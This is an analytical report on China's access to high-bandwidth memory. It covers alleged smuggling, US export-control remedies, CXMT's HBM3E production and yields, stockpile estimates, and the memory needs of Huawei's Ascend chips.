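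Faraday denied breaking any export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. Its president, Steve Wang, said nobody could recover HBM in this way. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) reported that Samsung would not confirm anything about its clients, but that people in the industry suspected its memory was still reaching China indirectly.

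The public evidence was suggestive but fairly thin. Patel, Nishball and Xie pointed out that revenue at the distributor CoAsia rose sharply in 2025, just after the controls came into force. One would expect this growth if the allegation were true, but revenue figures don't show where the memory went or what happened to it there.

The same kind of evidence supports the claim that the trade ended. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that revenue had returned to normal and that they believed the flow had stopped. They credited their private report to the authorities in January and the story they published afterwards, but added that HBM might still be getting through by other means. AI Frontiers repeated their judgement in February 2026 and still called on BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules.

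If they were right that the trade existed and had ended, publicity closed one channel within months, but the exclusion remained in the rules. Fourteen months after they reported the trade's end, smugglers were reportedly using throwaway processors again, this time to move a more advanced generation of memory. The Information didn't name the firms behind the newer trade, so its report doesn't link CoAsia or Faraday to it.

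### What the memory makers risk

Samsung and SK hynix can truthfully say they comply with the rules, but they still have reason to worry, because a seller's obligations under US export law often depend on what it knows or has reason to know. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead, and the December 2024 rule added eight. One concerns orders whose final user is unclear. BIS gave the example of a distributor with no factory ordering chipmaking equipment, and said the same care applied to advanced computing goods. A small design firm that orders large amounts of top-grade HBM for processors nobody buys would seem to raise much the same question about who the final user is.

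TSMC's case shows what can happen to a supplier that dealt only with an intermediary. Patel, Nishball and Xie say that Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo, and Patel and colleagues put the number of Ascend dies at more than 2.9 million. The discovery led to the US investigation and the order to stop exporting AI chips to China. Patel, Nishball and Xie also wrote that TSMC was being fined $1 billion, only twice its profit. They gave no source for the fine, and TSMC's profit must have been less than $500 million, because that is their figure for the purchases.

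The comparison is imperfect because TSMC manufactures each customer's own design and had a chance to notice that this one resembled Huawei's. An HBM3E stack is a standard part, so its manufacturer can't tell from the part where the buyer will use it. But HBM is scarce and expensive, and a manufacturer ought to know who is getting it.

Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the South Korean memory found in Huawei's Ascend 910C was of an older generation. That fits with purchases made before the ban. Samsung and SK Hynix would find it harder to explain HBM3E as pre-ban purchases, particularly in large quantities, because it entered volume production only in 2024. Stan reports that Huawei has told customers its next flagship chip will run largely on the two companies' memory.

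### Remedies and official responses

AI Frontiers made four proposals in February 2026 for stopping this kind of trade. The easiest is for BIS to warn chipmakers, packaging companies and other vendors to watch for advanced HBM packaged so that it can be removed easily. Such a warning might well lead an honest packaging company to refuse a suspicious order, but a dishonest one would ignore it, though it could no longer claim not to have known. Patel and colleagues already considered the existing red flags and customer checks insufficient, and the scheme they had exposed ran while some of those checks were in force.

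BIS tightened its checks on packaging in January 2025. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS implements additional due diligence measures*, one way to show that an advanced chip doesn't need a licence is for the company packaging it to attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The ceiling is higher if the package contains no HBM, so packagers already have a reason to record whether HBM is present. However, the test is meant to catch processors that are too powerful, and the ones in the November packages are weak.

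AI Frontiers also wants BIS to investigate the companies involved and punish any that knowingly broke the rules, as a signal to others. The ambiguity over "dominant function" would make violations hard to prove. AI Frontiers itself says the packages exploit a loophole, and a company that used a loophole can argue that it broke no rule. BIS would also need help from the governments of Taiwan and South Korea, where much of the evidence would be. BIS could make prosecution easier by defining "dominant function", or by extending the memory rule to packages with a lot of HBM and very little processing power. It would be hard to do either without also restricting the ordinary products that the exclusion was meant to spare.

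A third idea is to pay informants. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people who expose export violations out of the penalties collected. This suits the trade fairly well, because designers, packagers and couriers all see part of it, and the dealers The Information interviewed were willing to talk without payment. But the rewards depend on the government collecting penalties, and a small firm set up to order memory may have few assets that US authorities can seize. An informant in mainland China would also be taking a serious risk.

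The last proposal is a larger budget for BIS. AI Frontiers urged Congress to grant the $303 million the president had requested, a 60 percent increase, which implies a budget of about $190 million at the time. BIS has to spread its budget over every kind of controlled export, and more inspectors wouldn't settle what the exclusion means. The government can also put diplomacy ahead of enforcement. In November 2025, as part of trade talks with China, BIS suspended for a year a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies.

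Li (2025), in *Weekly news roundup*, reported that in June 2025 Taiwan added 601 entities, including Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, to its own export control list, so Taiwanese firms need a licence to ship to them. This makes direct sales riskier, but a sale to an unlisted trading company in Hong Kong is harder to catch unless the seller knows who is behind it.

In a television interview published on 22 November 2026, Bong Young-shik of Yonsei University in Seoul said US officials were considering whether to make semiconductor companies responsible for illegal exports, under rules modelled on banking law. According to EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026), he was talking about suspected smuggling of Nvidia's chips and thought the government had no clear answer yet. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.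 If a similar duty applied to memory, Samsung and SK hynix would have to keep asking questions after the first sale.

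## How much high-bandwidth memory China has

Chinese chipmakers have two sources of HBM besides smuggling. They bought a large stockpile of foreign stacks before the US restrictions took effect, and Chinese factories make a small but growing number. The stockpile has almost run out. The factories began producing HBM3E in quantity only in November 2026, and more than half of what they make doesn't work.

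### The stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate China's HBM stock at 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the four weeks before companies had to comply with the US controls. Samsung had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. US officials had been signalling for nine months that the controls were coming, according to AI Frontiers, which values the purchases in the final month alone at more than $1 billion.

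The figure of 13 million stacks seems to come from SemiAnalysis alone. AI Frontiers gives the same total, with 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million after it, though it attributes all of them to Samsung. Epoch AI uses 13 million as its starting point. If SemiAnalysis miscounted, the later estimates are wrong too.

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the stock Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that one in five packages failed during assembly, along with the loss of its memory. An Ascend 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight.

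| | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Whole stockpile | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's 80 percent | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 working Ascend 910Bs | 1.2 million |
| Used in 610,000 working Ascend 910Cs | 4.9 million |
| Lost in failed packages | 1.5 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

At the same failure rate, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory left some of the stock unused in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up all the memory by the end of 2026.

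Huawei's share of the stacks and the packaging yield are both guesses, and the number of additional 910Cs it could make depends heavily on them. If Huawei got 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, it could make only 150,000 additional chips, and with 90 percent it could make 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten points has the same effect.

The remainder also depends on how far back Ascend production is counted. Epoch AI subtracts only the Ascends that Huawei made from late 2024 onwards. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in all of 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all those chips drew on the 13 million stacks, and all the others were 910Bs, Huawei would have entered 2026 with fewer than 600,000 stacks, enough for about 57,000 910Cs. That would fit Patel and colleagues' September 2025 forecast that China would run out of foreign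 HBM by the end of that year. Some of the memory in the early 2024 chips presumably came from older purchases, so the actual remainder is probably between this figure and Epoch AI's.

The remaining stockpile is of limited use because it consists largely of 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks, which are too small and too slow for the Ascend 950DT. Huawei can use them only in older designs such as the 910C.

The Chinese government has acted as if the shortage were real. Patel and colleagues report that during trade talks in 2025, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

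### A large memory maker with little HBM

CXMT, which makes most of China's HBM, took 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). But almost all of that revenue came from ordinary memory for computers, servers and phones.

Chipmakers usually measure capacity by how many wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, they can process each month. According to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 but used only about 5,000 of them for HBM. They expected it to use 30,000 of 350,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026.

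CXMT's backing lets it run an HBM line at a loss for years if the government wants it to. The company started in 2016 as a project of the city of Hefei, which put up about 80 percent of the money for its first phase. It licensed its basic technology from the owner of patents once held by Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers from South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. It didn't make an annual profit until 2025, by which time it had accumulated losses of about 37 billion yuan.

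CXMT moved quickly once it turned to HBM3E. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues thought the company was still struggling to produce a steady supply of eight-layer HBM3 stacks, and saw a growing chance that it would skip that generation. On 31 August The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, a trial run before full manufacturing, and said that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory with their processors. In late October two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers, and one of the two people expected limited production within two months.

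That person turned out to be right about the timing. Morgan Stanley analysts wrote on 5 December that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM3E in November, according to *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026).

### Yield and quality

Reuters' sources said that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. Morgan Stanley estimates CXMT's yield at about 40 percent, while Nomura estimates about 25 percent after final testing.

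These numbers may conflict less than they appear to, because HBM can fail at two stages. The manufacturer first tests the DRAM dies on the wafer and discards the bad ones. It then stacks the good dies, and some of the finished stacks don't work. In June, Wang and colleagues modelled CXMT's yield for eight-layer HBM3 as 35 percent at the wafer stage and 70 percent at the stacking stage, or about 25 percent overall. If Morgan Stanley's 40 percent covers only the wafer stage, a stacking yield of about 63 percent would bring the overall yield down to Nomura's 25 percent. 林 doesn't say which stage the bank measured. For now, 25 percent is the safer figure for finished stacks, since Nomura's estimate explicitly includes the final test and falls within the range Reuters heard.

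Press coverage adds little support for the 40 percent yield figure. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) takes it from Morgan Stanley's note, and 장 (2026) repeats it two days later in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*.

CXMT's yield will probably improve. 快科技 cites reports that Samsung and SK hynix had yields of only 10 to 20 percent when they began making HBM3E in 2024, and analysts now estimate their yields at about 70 percent. Morgan Stanley says CXMT is aiming for 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027. That would be a faster improvement than the South Korean companies made, though they had about a decade of experience with HBM when they started on HBM3E and could buy whatever equipment they wanted.

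Working stacks from CXMT are also slower than South Korean ones. One of Reuters' sources said that in testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than SK hynix's HBM3E. If the source meant bandwidth, that puts a CXMT stack below about 1,020 gigabytes a second, the midpoint between the two generations' top speeds. CXMT has sent customers two versions, a standard design and one modified to raise the yield, and the source didn't distinguish between them.

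Wang and colleagues believe Chinese accelerator companies would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it through any channel. But they expect the bandwidth gap between foreign and Chinese memory to close, because Huawei and CXMT are planning custom memory that doesn't have to follow the industry standard.

### What yield does to cost

A factory spends nearly as much on a stack that fails as on one that works, so the good stacks have to pay for the bad ones:

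$$\text{cost of a good stack} = \frac{\text{cost of each attempt}}{\text{yield}}$$

The table applies this to an invented cost of $100 per attempt.

| Yield | Good stacks from 1,000 attempts | Cost of each good stack | Compared with a 70 percent yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | $500 | 3.5 times |
| 25% | 250 | $400 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 300 | $333 | 2.3 times |
| 40% | 400 | $250 | 1.75 times |
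| 70% | 700 | $143 | 1 |

By Reuters' figures, a working CXMT stack costs 2.3 to 3.5 times as much to make as one from SK hynix, even if each attempt costs the two companies the same. Each attempt probably costs CXMT more. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT spends over 30 percent more than its larger rivals on each bit of DDR5, its main product for computers, although part of that gap must come from lower yields. Reuters' source expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory.

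The simple formula exaggerates a little, because a die that fails on the wafer never reaches the stacking line. With $S$ for the cost of the silicon in one stack, $A$ for the cost of assembling it, $f$ for the wafer yield and $b$ for the stacking yield, the cost is

$$\frac{S}{f \times b} + \frac{A}{b}$$

With Wang and colleagues' yields, CXMT pays for 4.1 stacks' worth of silicon but only 1.4 stacks' worth of assembly for each good stack. If silicon accounted for $80 of the $100, a good stack would cost about $355, compared with $408 under the simple formula.

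Low yield matters at least as much for volume as for cost. At a 25 percent yield, CXMT's 30,000 wafers a month produce only as many good stacks as about 11,000 would at 70 percent. A subsidy can cover the extra cost of each stack, but it doesn't increase the number of working dies per wafer.

### The limits set by equipment

According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT loses most of its HBM at the wafer stage, where nearly two in three dies fail. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies, so each is more likely to contain a defect, and they must meet stricter requirements. CXMT's main manufacturing process is also behind. The industry normally reaches DRAM yields of 85 to 90 percent on a comparable process, but Wang and colleagues suspect that CXMT's yields are still lower, even for its ordinary products.

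Export controls make this harder to fix. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT prints its dies with deep ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. To draw finer features, it has to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and causes more defects. Chinese companies can't get the alternative, extreme ultraviolet lithography. Wang and colleagues think CXMT could still move to its next process without it, as Micron did, but they expect lower yields at first.

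The stacking stage depends less on restricted machines. Making a stack involves etching holes through the silicon, filling them with metal, grinding the wafers thin, cutting out the dies and bonding them together. Epoch AI lists the machines that fill the holes as controlled. Those that etch the holes are only partly controlled, because the controls cover the American company Lam Research but not Japan's Tokyo Electron. Cutting and bonding equipment is mostly unrestricted, except for South Korean bonding machines designed for HBM3. Patel and colleagues say that older bonding machines will work if the factory runs them more slowly, at little extra cost.

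Even so, Wang and colleagues call stacking the main obstacle for CXMT. The problem is more the skill to use the machines than access to them. Thin dies crack, warp and come apart under heat, and one bad layer ruins the whole stack. Taller stacks are riskier because they need more bonding steps. If each of eight bonding steps is equally likely to succeed, a stacking yield of 70 percent means that each step works 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, a twelve-layer stack would work only 59 percent of the time, which would lower the overall yield from 25 percent to about 20 percent. This is a good reason to expect mostly eight-layer stacks from CXMT at first, as Epoch AI does.

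CXMT also needs somewhere to stack the memory chips. Its 17.1 billion yuan stacking factory in Shanghai was due to be ready in mid-2026, but Nomura says completion has slipped to the end of the year. Packaging companies such as Tongfu Microelectronics and JCET have been building up their own capacity, so CXMT doesn't depend entirely on the new plant. Patel and colleagues conclude that controls aimed at CXMT alone would fail, since it can hand the restricted steps to other companies.

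The US has not targeted CXMT very aggressively. In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List but left out CXMT. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45 percent of its revenue from China. CXMT had expected to be listed and had already bought years' worth of tools. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it would have trouble both expanding and moving to newer generations.

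If that is right, the controls will start to hurt CXMT at about the time it plans to grow fastest. AI Frontiers recommends that Washington add CXMT to the Entity List and press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China. A servicing ban could reduce existing output, which a ban on new sales can't do. But it would need Dutch agreement, and BIS appears to have shelved an Entity List proposal in 2025 to protect trade talks with Beijing.

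### Other Chinese makers

Epoch AI counts HBM from only one other Chinese firm before 2029, a smaller memory company called XMC. For its model, Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. XMC's share is small enough that doubling it would hardly change the total.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM, which AI Frontiers thought either CXMT or Huawei and its partners might make. 快科技 connects a recent Huawei conference paper with this effort and says that Huawei can take more technical risks with a design meant only for its Ascend processors than CXMT can with HBM3E, which has to suit several customers. If CXMT makes the DRAM dies for Huawei's custom memory, that memory will compete with CXMT's standard HBM3E for the same wafers.

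### Three forecasts for 2026

Published forecasts of China's HBM output in 2026 differ by a factor of more than four, partly because they use different units. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers forecast about 7 million "dies" from all Chinese makers, enough for 600,000 accelerators. That figure must refer to stacks, because 7 million stacks would supply 612,500 accelerators if each used eight and 70 percent of the packages worked. Seven million single dies would make fewer than 900,000 stacks, too few for 600,000 accelerators.

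Epoch AI estimates 240,000 finished Ascend 950DTs, each with four 24-gigabyte stacks, out of about 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds. The 950DTs contain 960,000 stacks, but making them would take 1.2 million if a fifth of the packages fail, as with older Ascends. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, so CXMT and XMC together would have to make about 1.5 million stacks.

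| Forecast | Stacks | Size of each stack | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2 million | 16 GB | 32 million GB |
| AI Frontiers | 7 million | 16 GB | 112 million GB |
| Epoch AI | about 1.5 million | 24 GB | about 37 million GB |

The Ascend 910C, the chip that both Patel and colleagues and AI Frontiers had in mind, uses 16-gigabyte stacks. Measured in gigabytes, Patel and colleagues' estimate is close to Epoch AI's, and AI Frontiers' is about three times higher.

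Timing can account for most of that difference. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, enough for 80 stacks of eight. At a 25 percent yield, 20 of those stacks would be good. If CXMT had used 30,000 wafers a month for HBM throughout 2026, it would have made 7.2 million stacks, almost exactly AI Frontiers' number. But Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to reach that rate at the end of the year. Epoch AI also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so the chips of 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT increased production steadily from 5,000 wafers a month, it would have started about 110,000 wafers in that period, enough for 2.2 million stacks.

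Epoch AI says that these two adjustments cut its own estimate by three quarters. AI Frontiers doesn't show how it reached 7 million. A full year at the December rate would give the same figure, but AI Frontiers may have used another method.

The latest news suggests that even the lower forecasts were too high for the memory that matters most. CXMT's HBM3E went into mass production in November, and few of those stacks can have reached a finished accelerator before the end of the year. To build 240,000 950DTs from Chinese memory in 2026, Huawei would have needed over a million stacks of HBM3 or something comparable from CXMT and XMC by the autumn. But in June CXMT was still having trouble with HBM3, and in October Reuters' sources said Chinese chip designers were desperate enough for memory to take a product that mostly failed. Patel and colleagues' forecast of 2 million could still be about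 right if it includes older generations. They also correctly predicted in 2025 that CXMT would probably manage HBM3E in 2026.

### Growth to 2028 and 2030

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. This would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2028. The table converts their forecast into stacks, using the same rough arithmetic and five-month delay as before.

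| Year | Wafers | Good stacks at 25% yield | Good stacks at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 110,000 | 2.2 million | 4.4 million |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 7.7 million | 15 million |
| 2028 | 725,000 | 15 million | 29 million |

These are eight-layer stacks. Twelve-layer stacks would each hold more memory, but a wafer would produce at least a third fewer of them. Even if its yield stayed as poor as in 2026, CXMT would make more stacks in 2028 than China bought in its whole stockpiling campaign, and they would be a much better type.

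Morgan Stanley is more cautious about 2027. It expects enough Chinese HBM3E for about 800,000 accelerators and says that more than 80 percent of the AI chips China ships that year will lack it, which implies total shipments of over 4 million. The table's lower estimate for 2027, after losing a fifth in packaging, would supply about 770,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, or twice as many with four. The bank's forecast therefore doesn't depend on CXMT reaching its yield targets, and may well prove too pessimistic if CXMT does.

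Growth on this scale would still leave China far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The accelerators Huawei could build from Chinese HBM would have the combined memory bandwidth of 300,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's weak processors will increasingly hold it back by then, so more memory will help it less.

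Forecasts for 2030 are much less certain. Epoch AI suggests that CXMT could use ten times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Its estimate combines analysts' expectation that CXMT will triple its total capacity with a rise in HBM's share of that capacity to about 30 percent. Nomura reports a target of about 600,000 wafers a month in 2030, up from 350,000 now. If HBM took 32 percent of those wafers, the increase would be only a little over sixfold. At the same share, Patel and colleagues' older forecast of 490,000 wafers would imply about a fivefold increase.

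Other Chinese companies, including the smaller DRAM makers JHICC and Swaysure, could add to this. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's memory makers together process 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce computing capacity equal to 12 to 18 million H100s a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

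All these projections require CXMT to give up a more profitable business. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, according to Wang and colleagues, and earns a much higher margin during the current memory shortage. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway and have built that pressure into their forecast. But CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing sets out how it will spend 29.5 billion yuan without mentioning HBM.

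## Which Chinese chips need HBM3E

The demand for HBM3E comes from Huawei's newest chips for decode and training, the Ascend 950DT and the coming 960DT, and from rival designers who want similar memory. Most of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 don't need HBM3E. Half are 950PRs, whose memory is probably closer to LPDDR than to conventional HBM, and most of the others are 910Cs, which use older HBM.

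| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Stacks | Known or likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 8 | Samsung and SK hynix, mostly from the stockpile |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | HiBL 1.0, probably similar to LPDDR | 128 or 112 GB | 1.6 or 1.4 TB/s | Probably none | Possibly CXMT |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | HiZQ 2.0, in the range of HBM3E | 144 or 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 4 | CXMT, XMC or smuggled |
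| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Probably HBM3E | About 250 to 288 GB | 8 to 9.6 TB/s | Probably 8 | Reportedly Samsung and SK hynix for the most part |
| Cambricon 690 | HBM3 | Probably 192 GB | Unknown | Probably 8 | Unknown |

Each memory stack in the 910C holds 16 gigabytes and transfers 400 gigabytes a second, which is within the range of HBM2E. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC in the chip as well as the South Korean memory. The 910C is therefore a poor guide to what Huawei can build from parts it can get today.

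Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a set of technical notes that draws on Huawei's white paper, lists a cheaper version of the 950PR with 112 gigabytes of memory and 1.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Both figures are seven-eighths of the full version's, as they would be if Huawei had switched off one of eight memory modules. Each module would then supply 200 gigabytes a second, less than half of what an HBM2E stack can. This supports Epoch AI's view that the memory is not ordinary HBM.

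The 950DT also comes in two memory sizes, 144 and 96 gigabytes, but both have a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Huawei lists 768 gigabytes of memory for its Atlas 650E server, which holds eight 950DTs, so each must be the 96-gigabyte version. The server's stated computing power matches chips with 28 of their 36 processor cores in use. Huawei accepted less memory and a weaker processor in this server but kept the full bandwidth.

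Huawei expects to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a report on the company's annual conference. A system of 4,096 chips will have up to one petabyte of HBM, or roughly 250 gigabytes per chip. In 2025 Xu promised that the 960 would have twice the 950's memory and bandwidth, which would be 288 gigabytes and 8 terabytes a second if he meant the larger 950DT. The bandwidth could be as high as 9.6 terabytes a second, because Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 14.4 for the later Ascend 970, which Xu said would have at least 1.5 times the 960's bandwidth.

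Eight 36-gigabyte stacks would give the 960DT its 288 gigabytes, and each would have to deliver between 1 and 1.2 terabytes a second. HBM3E can reach that speed, but with standard HBM3, Huawei would need ten to twelve stacks.

The broker Guohai Securities wrote in a research note that Cambricon's 690 has 196 gigabytes of HBM3, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). The number is probably a misprint, since no combination of standard stacks adds up to 196, while eight 24-gigabyte stacks make 192. Guohai also wrote that the 690 had entered mass production in early 2026, but Reuters still described it as unreleased in September.

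Fewer memory figures are available for the current chips from MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Alibaba's T-Head. T-Head has been testing CXMT's HBM3E, so it presumably plans to use it in a chip. Reuters reported that MetaX and Iluvatar had raised their prices about as much as Huawei and Cambricon, and it linked the increases to the cost of HBM. The increases hint that MetaX and Iluvatar depend on HBM too, but don't show which generation they use.

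### Why the old stockpile doesn't fit

According to Epoch AI, the 96-gigabyte 950DT has four memory sites, each of which needs a 24-gigabyte stack. Four of the stockpile's 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks would provide 64 gigabytes, too little even for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Their combined bandwidth would be about 1.8 terabytes a second, less than half the chip's 4 terabytes a second, and Huawei would need nine stacks to match it.

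Huawei also couldn't use older memory and accept a slower chip, because the circuits that connect a processor to its memory have to match the memory's generation. HBM2E and HBM3 both have 1,024 data connections, but HBM2E groups them into 8 channels and HBM3 into 16, and the two run at different voltages. A processor made for one generally can't use the other.

The mismatch also affects what smugglers can usefully sell. Epoch AI assumes that the memory smuggled into China in 2025 was HBM3 or HBM3E and that Huawei put it in 910Cs. That assumption fits poorly with the 910C's design, which was made for HBM2E. The HBM2E in the alleged Taiwanese trade would have suited the 910C but would be of no use in a 950DT. As Huawei moves to newer chips, dealers have to find newer memory, and the Shenzhen broker was quoting HBM3E in November.

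### What four terabytes a second requires

Dividing the 950DT's bandwidth among its four sites gives the speed that each stack must reach:

$$\frac{4{,}000\ \text{GB/s}}{4\ \text{stacks}} = 1{,}000\ \text{GB/s per stack}$$

Each stack has 1,024 data connections, and each connection has to run at about 7.8 gigabits per second. Standard HBM3 runs at 6.4, so four stacks would supply about 3.3 terabytes per second, 18 percent less than required. The fastest HBM3E runs at 9.6, which is more than enough. Epoch AI describes the requirement as "HBM3-class memory or better", but by this arithmetic standard HBM3 isn't quite fast enough.

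HBM3E from Samsung or SK hynix could therefore run a 950DT at full speed, while CXMT's first stacks might not, though this is an inference rather than a reported finding. If CXMT's HBM3E has only the bandwidth of standard HBM3, as one of Reuters' sources may have meant, the chip's maximum speed for a single user of the 70-billion-parameter model falls from 57 tokens a second to 47. A buyer with no better option would surely accept the slower speed, but buyers who can get South Korean stacks have a reason to pay more for them.

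The inference depends on Epoch AI's count of four sites and on the memory having the standard number of connections. If Huawei's own memory has more connections, each connection could run more slowly.

The 144-gigabyte version probably has four stacks as well, since its bandwidth is the same. Each would then hold 36 gigabytes, which in HBM3E takes twelve layers of DRAM instead of eight. CXMT will probably make mostly eight-layer stacks at first, so the larger 950DT is likely to depend more on South Korean memory. That could be why Huawei chose the smaller version for the Atlas 650E, although cost is an equally plausible reason.

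### Huawei's own-brand HBM

Huawei says it has its own memory, and Xu announced two types in September 2025. HiBL 1.0, for the 950PR, was supposed to be more cost-effective than HBM3E, while HiZQ 2.0 would give the 950DT its higher bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) called it a bold claim that Huawei's memory would compete with Samsung's and SK hynix's.

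*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that fourteen months later, Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source, and no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Morgan Stanley dates the start of CXMT's mass production to the same month. The likely explanation for the 950PR is that its memory isn't really HBM. The 950DT's stacks could come from small batches by CXMT and XMC, from abroad, or from both. The HiZQ name doesn't show who made the DRAM, because a company can design a memory product and have others make the DRAM inside it.

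The Information reports that customers can bring Samsung or SK hynix stacks for Huawei's next chip, the 960DT. This is possible only if the chip's logic die works with standard HBM, so Huawei can't have built it solely around an incompatible memory of its own. Tom's Hardware thought it reasonable to assume that the 960 would use HiZQ memory but noted that Huawei hadn't confirmed this. HiZQ may follow the industry standard closely enough for South Korean stacks to replace it, or Huawei may have kept the standard connection as a fallback.

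Huawei is also working on a more ambitious HBM design. According to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), the design has twice the density of data connections found in Samsung's and SK hynix's mass-produced chips, and Huawei will present it at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. A stack with 2,048 connections would need each one to run at only about 4 gigabits per second to deliver a terabyte a second. That is slower per connection than HBM3, which would suit a Chinese manufacturer that has trouble making fast memory.

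TechNode adds that Bloomberg's report didn't establish how close the design is to production. A logic die also needs matching connections, so the design is very unlikely to help with the 960DT, which Huawei plans to have ready in the same quarter as the conference. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, is a more realistic candidate. Epoch AI takes that chip's planned bandwidth as a sign that Huawei expects its suppliers to offer memory between HBM3E and HBM4 by then.

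### Customers who find their own memory

Huawei has reportedly told customers that the 960DT will run mostly on South Korean memory, according to Stan. Huawei has asked some customers to find that memory themselves.

The request would make commercial sense, because Huawei's shortage of memory is worse than its shortage of logic dies. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month from the chipmaker SMIC to meet their baseline forecast for Ascend production. They conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A customer who supplies HBM may therefore get chips that Huawei couldn't otherwise finish.

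Manufacturers often assemble products from parts the customer has bought, but the customer normally buys them from an authorised supplier, with a warranty. Here the customer has to buy them on the grey market and takes on costs and risks that Huawei would otherwise bear.

With eight stacks per chip, a full 960 system of 4,096 chips would need 32,768 stacks, which would cost about $131 million at the broker's price. Some would be lost in assembly. If one package in five failed, as Epoch AI assumes for older Ascends, the customer would have to buy about 41,000 stacks for $164 million, unless Huawei agreed to replace the memory in failed packages. The customer also bears the risk that prices will fall. CXMT hopes to double its yield by the middle of 2027, and if it succeeds, memory bought at the end of 2026 could look very expensive.

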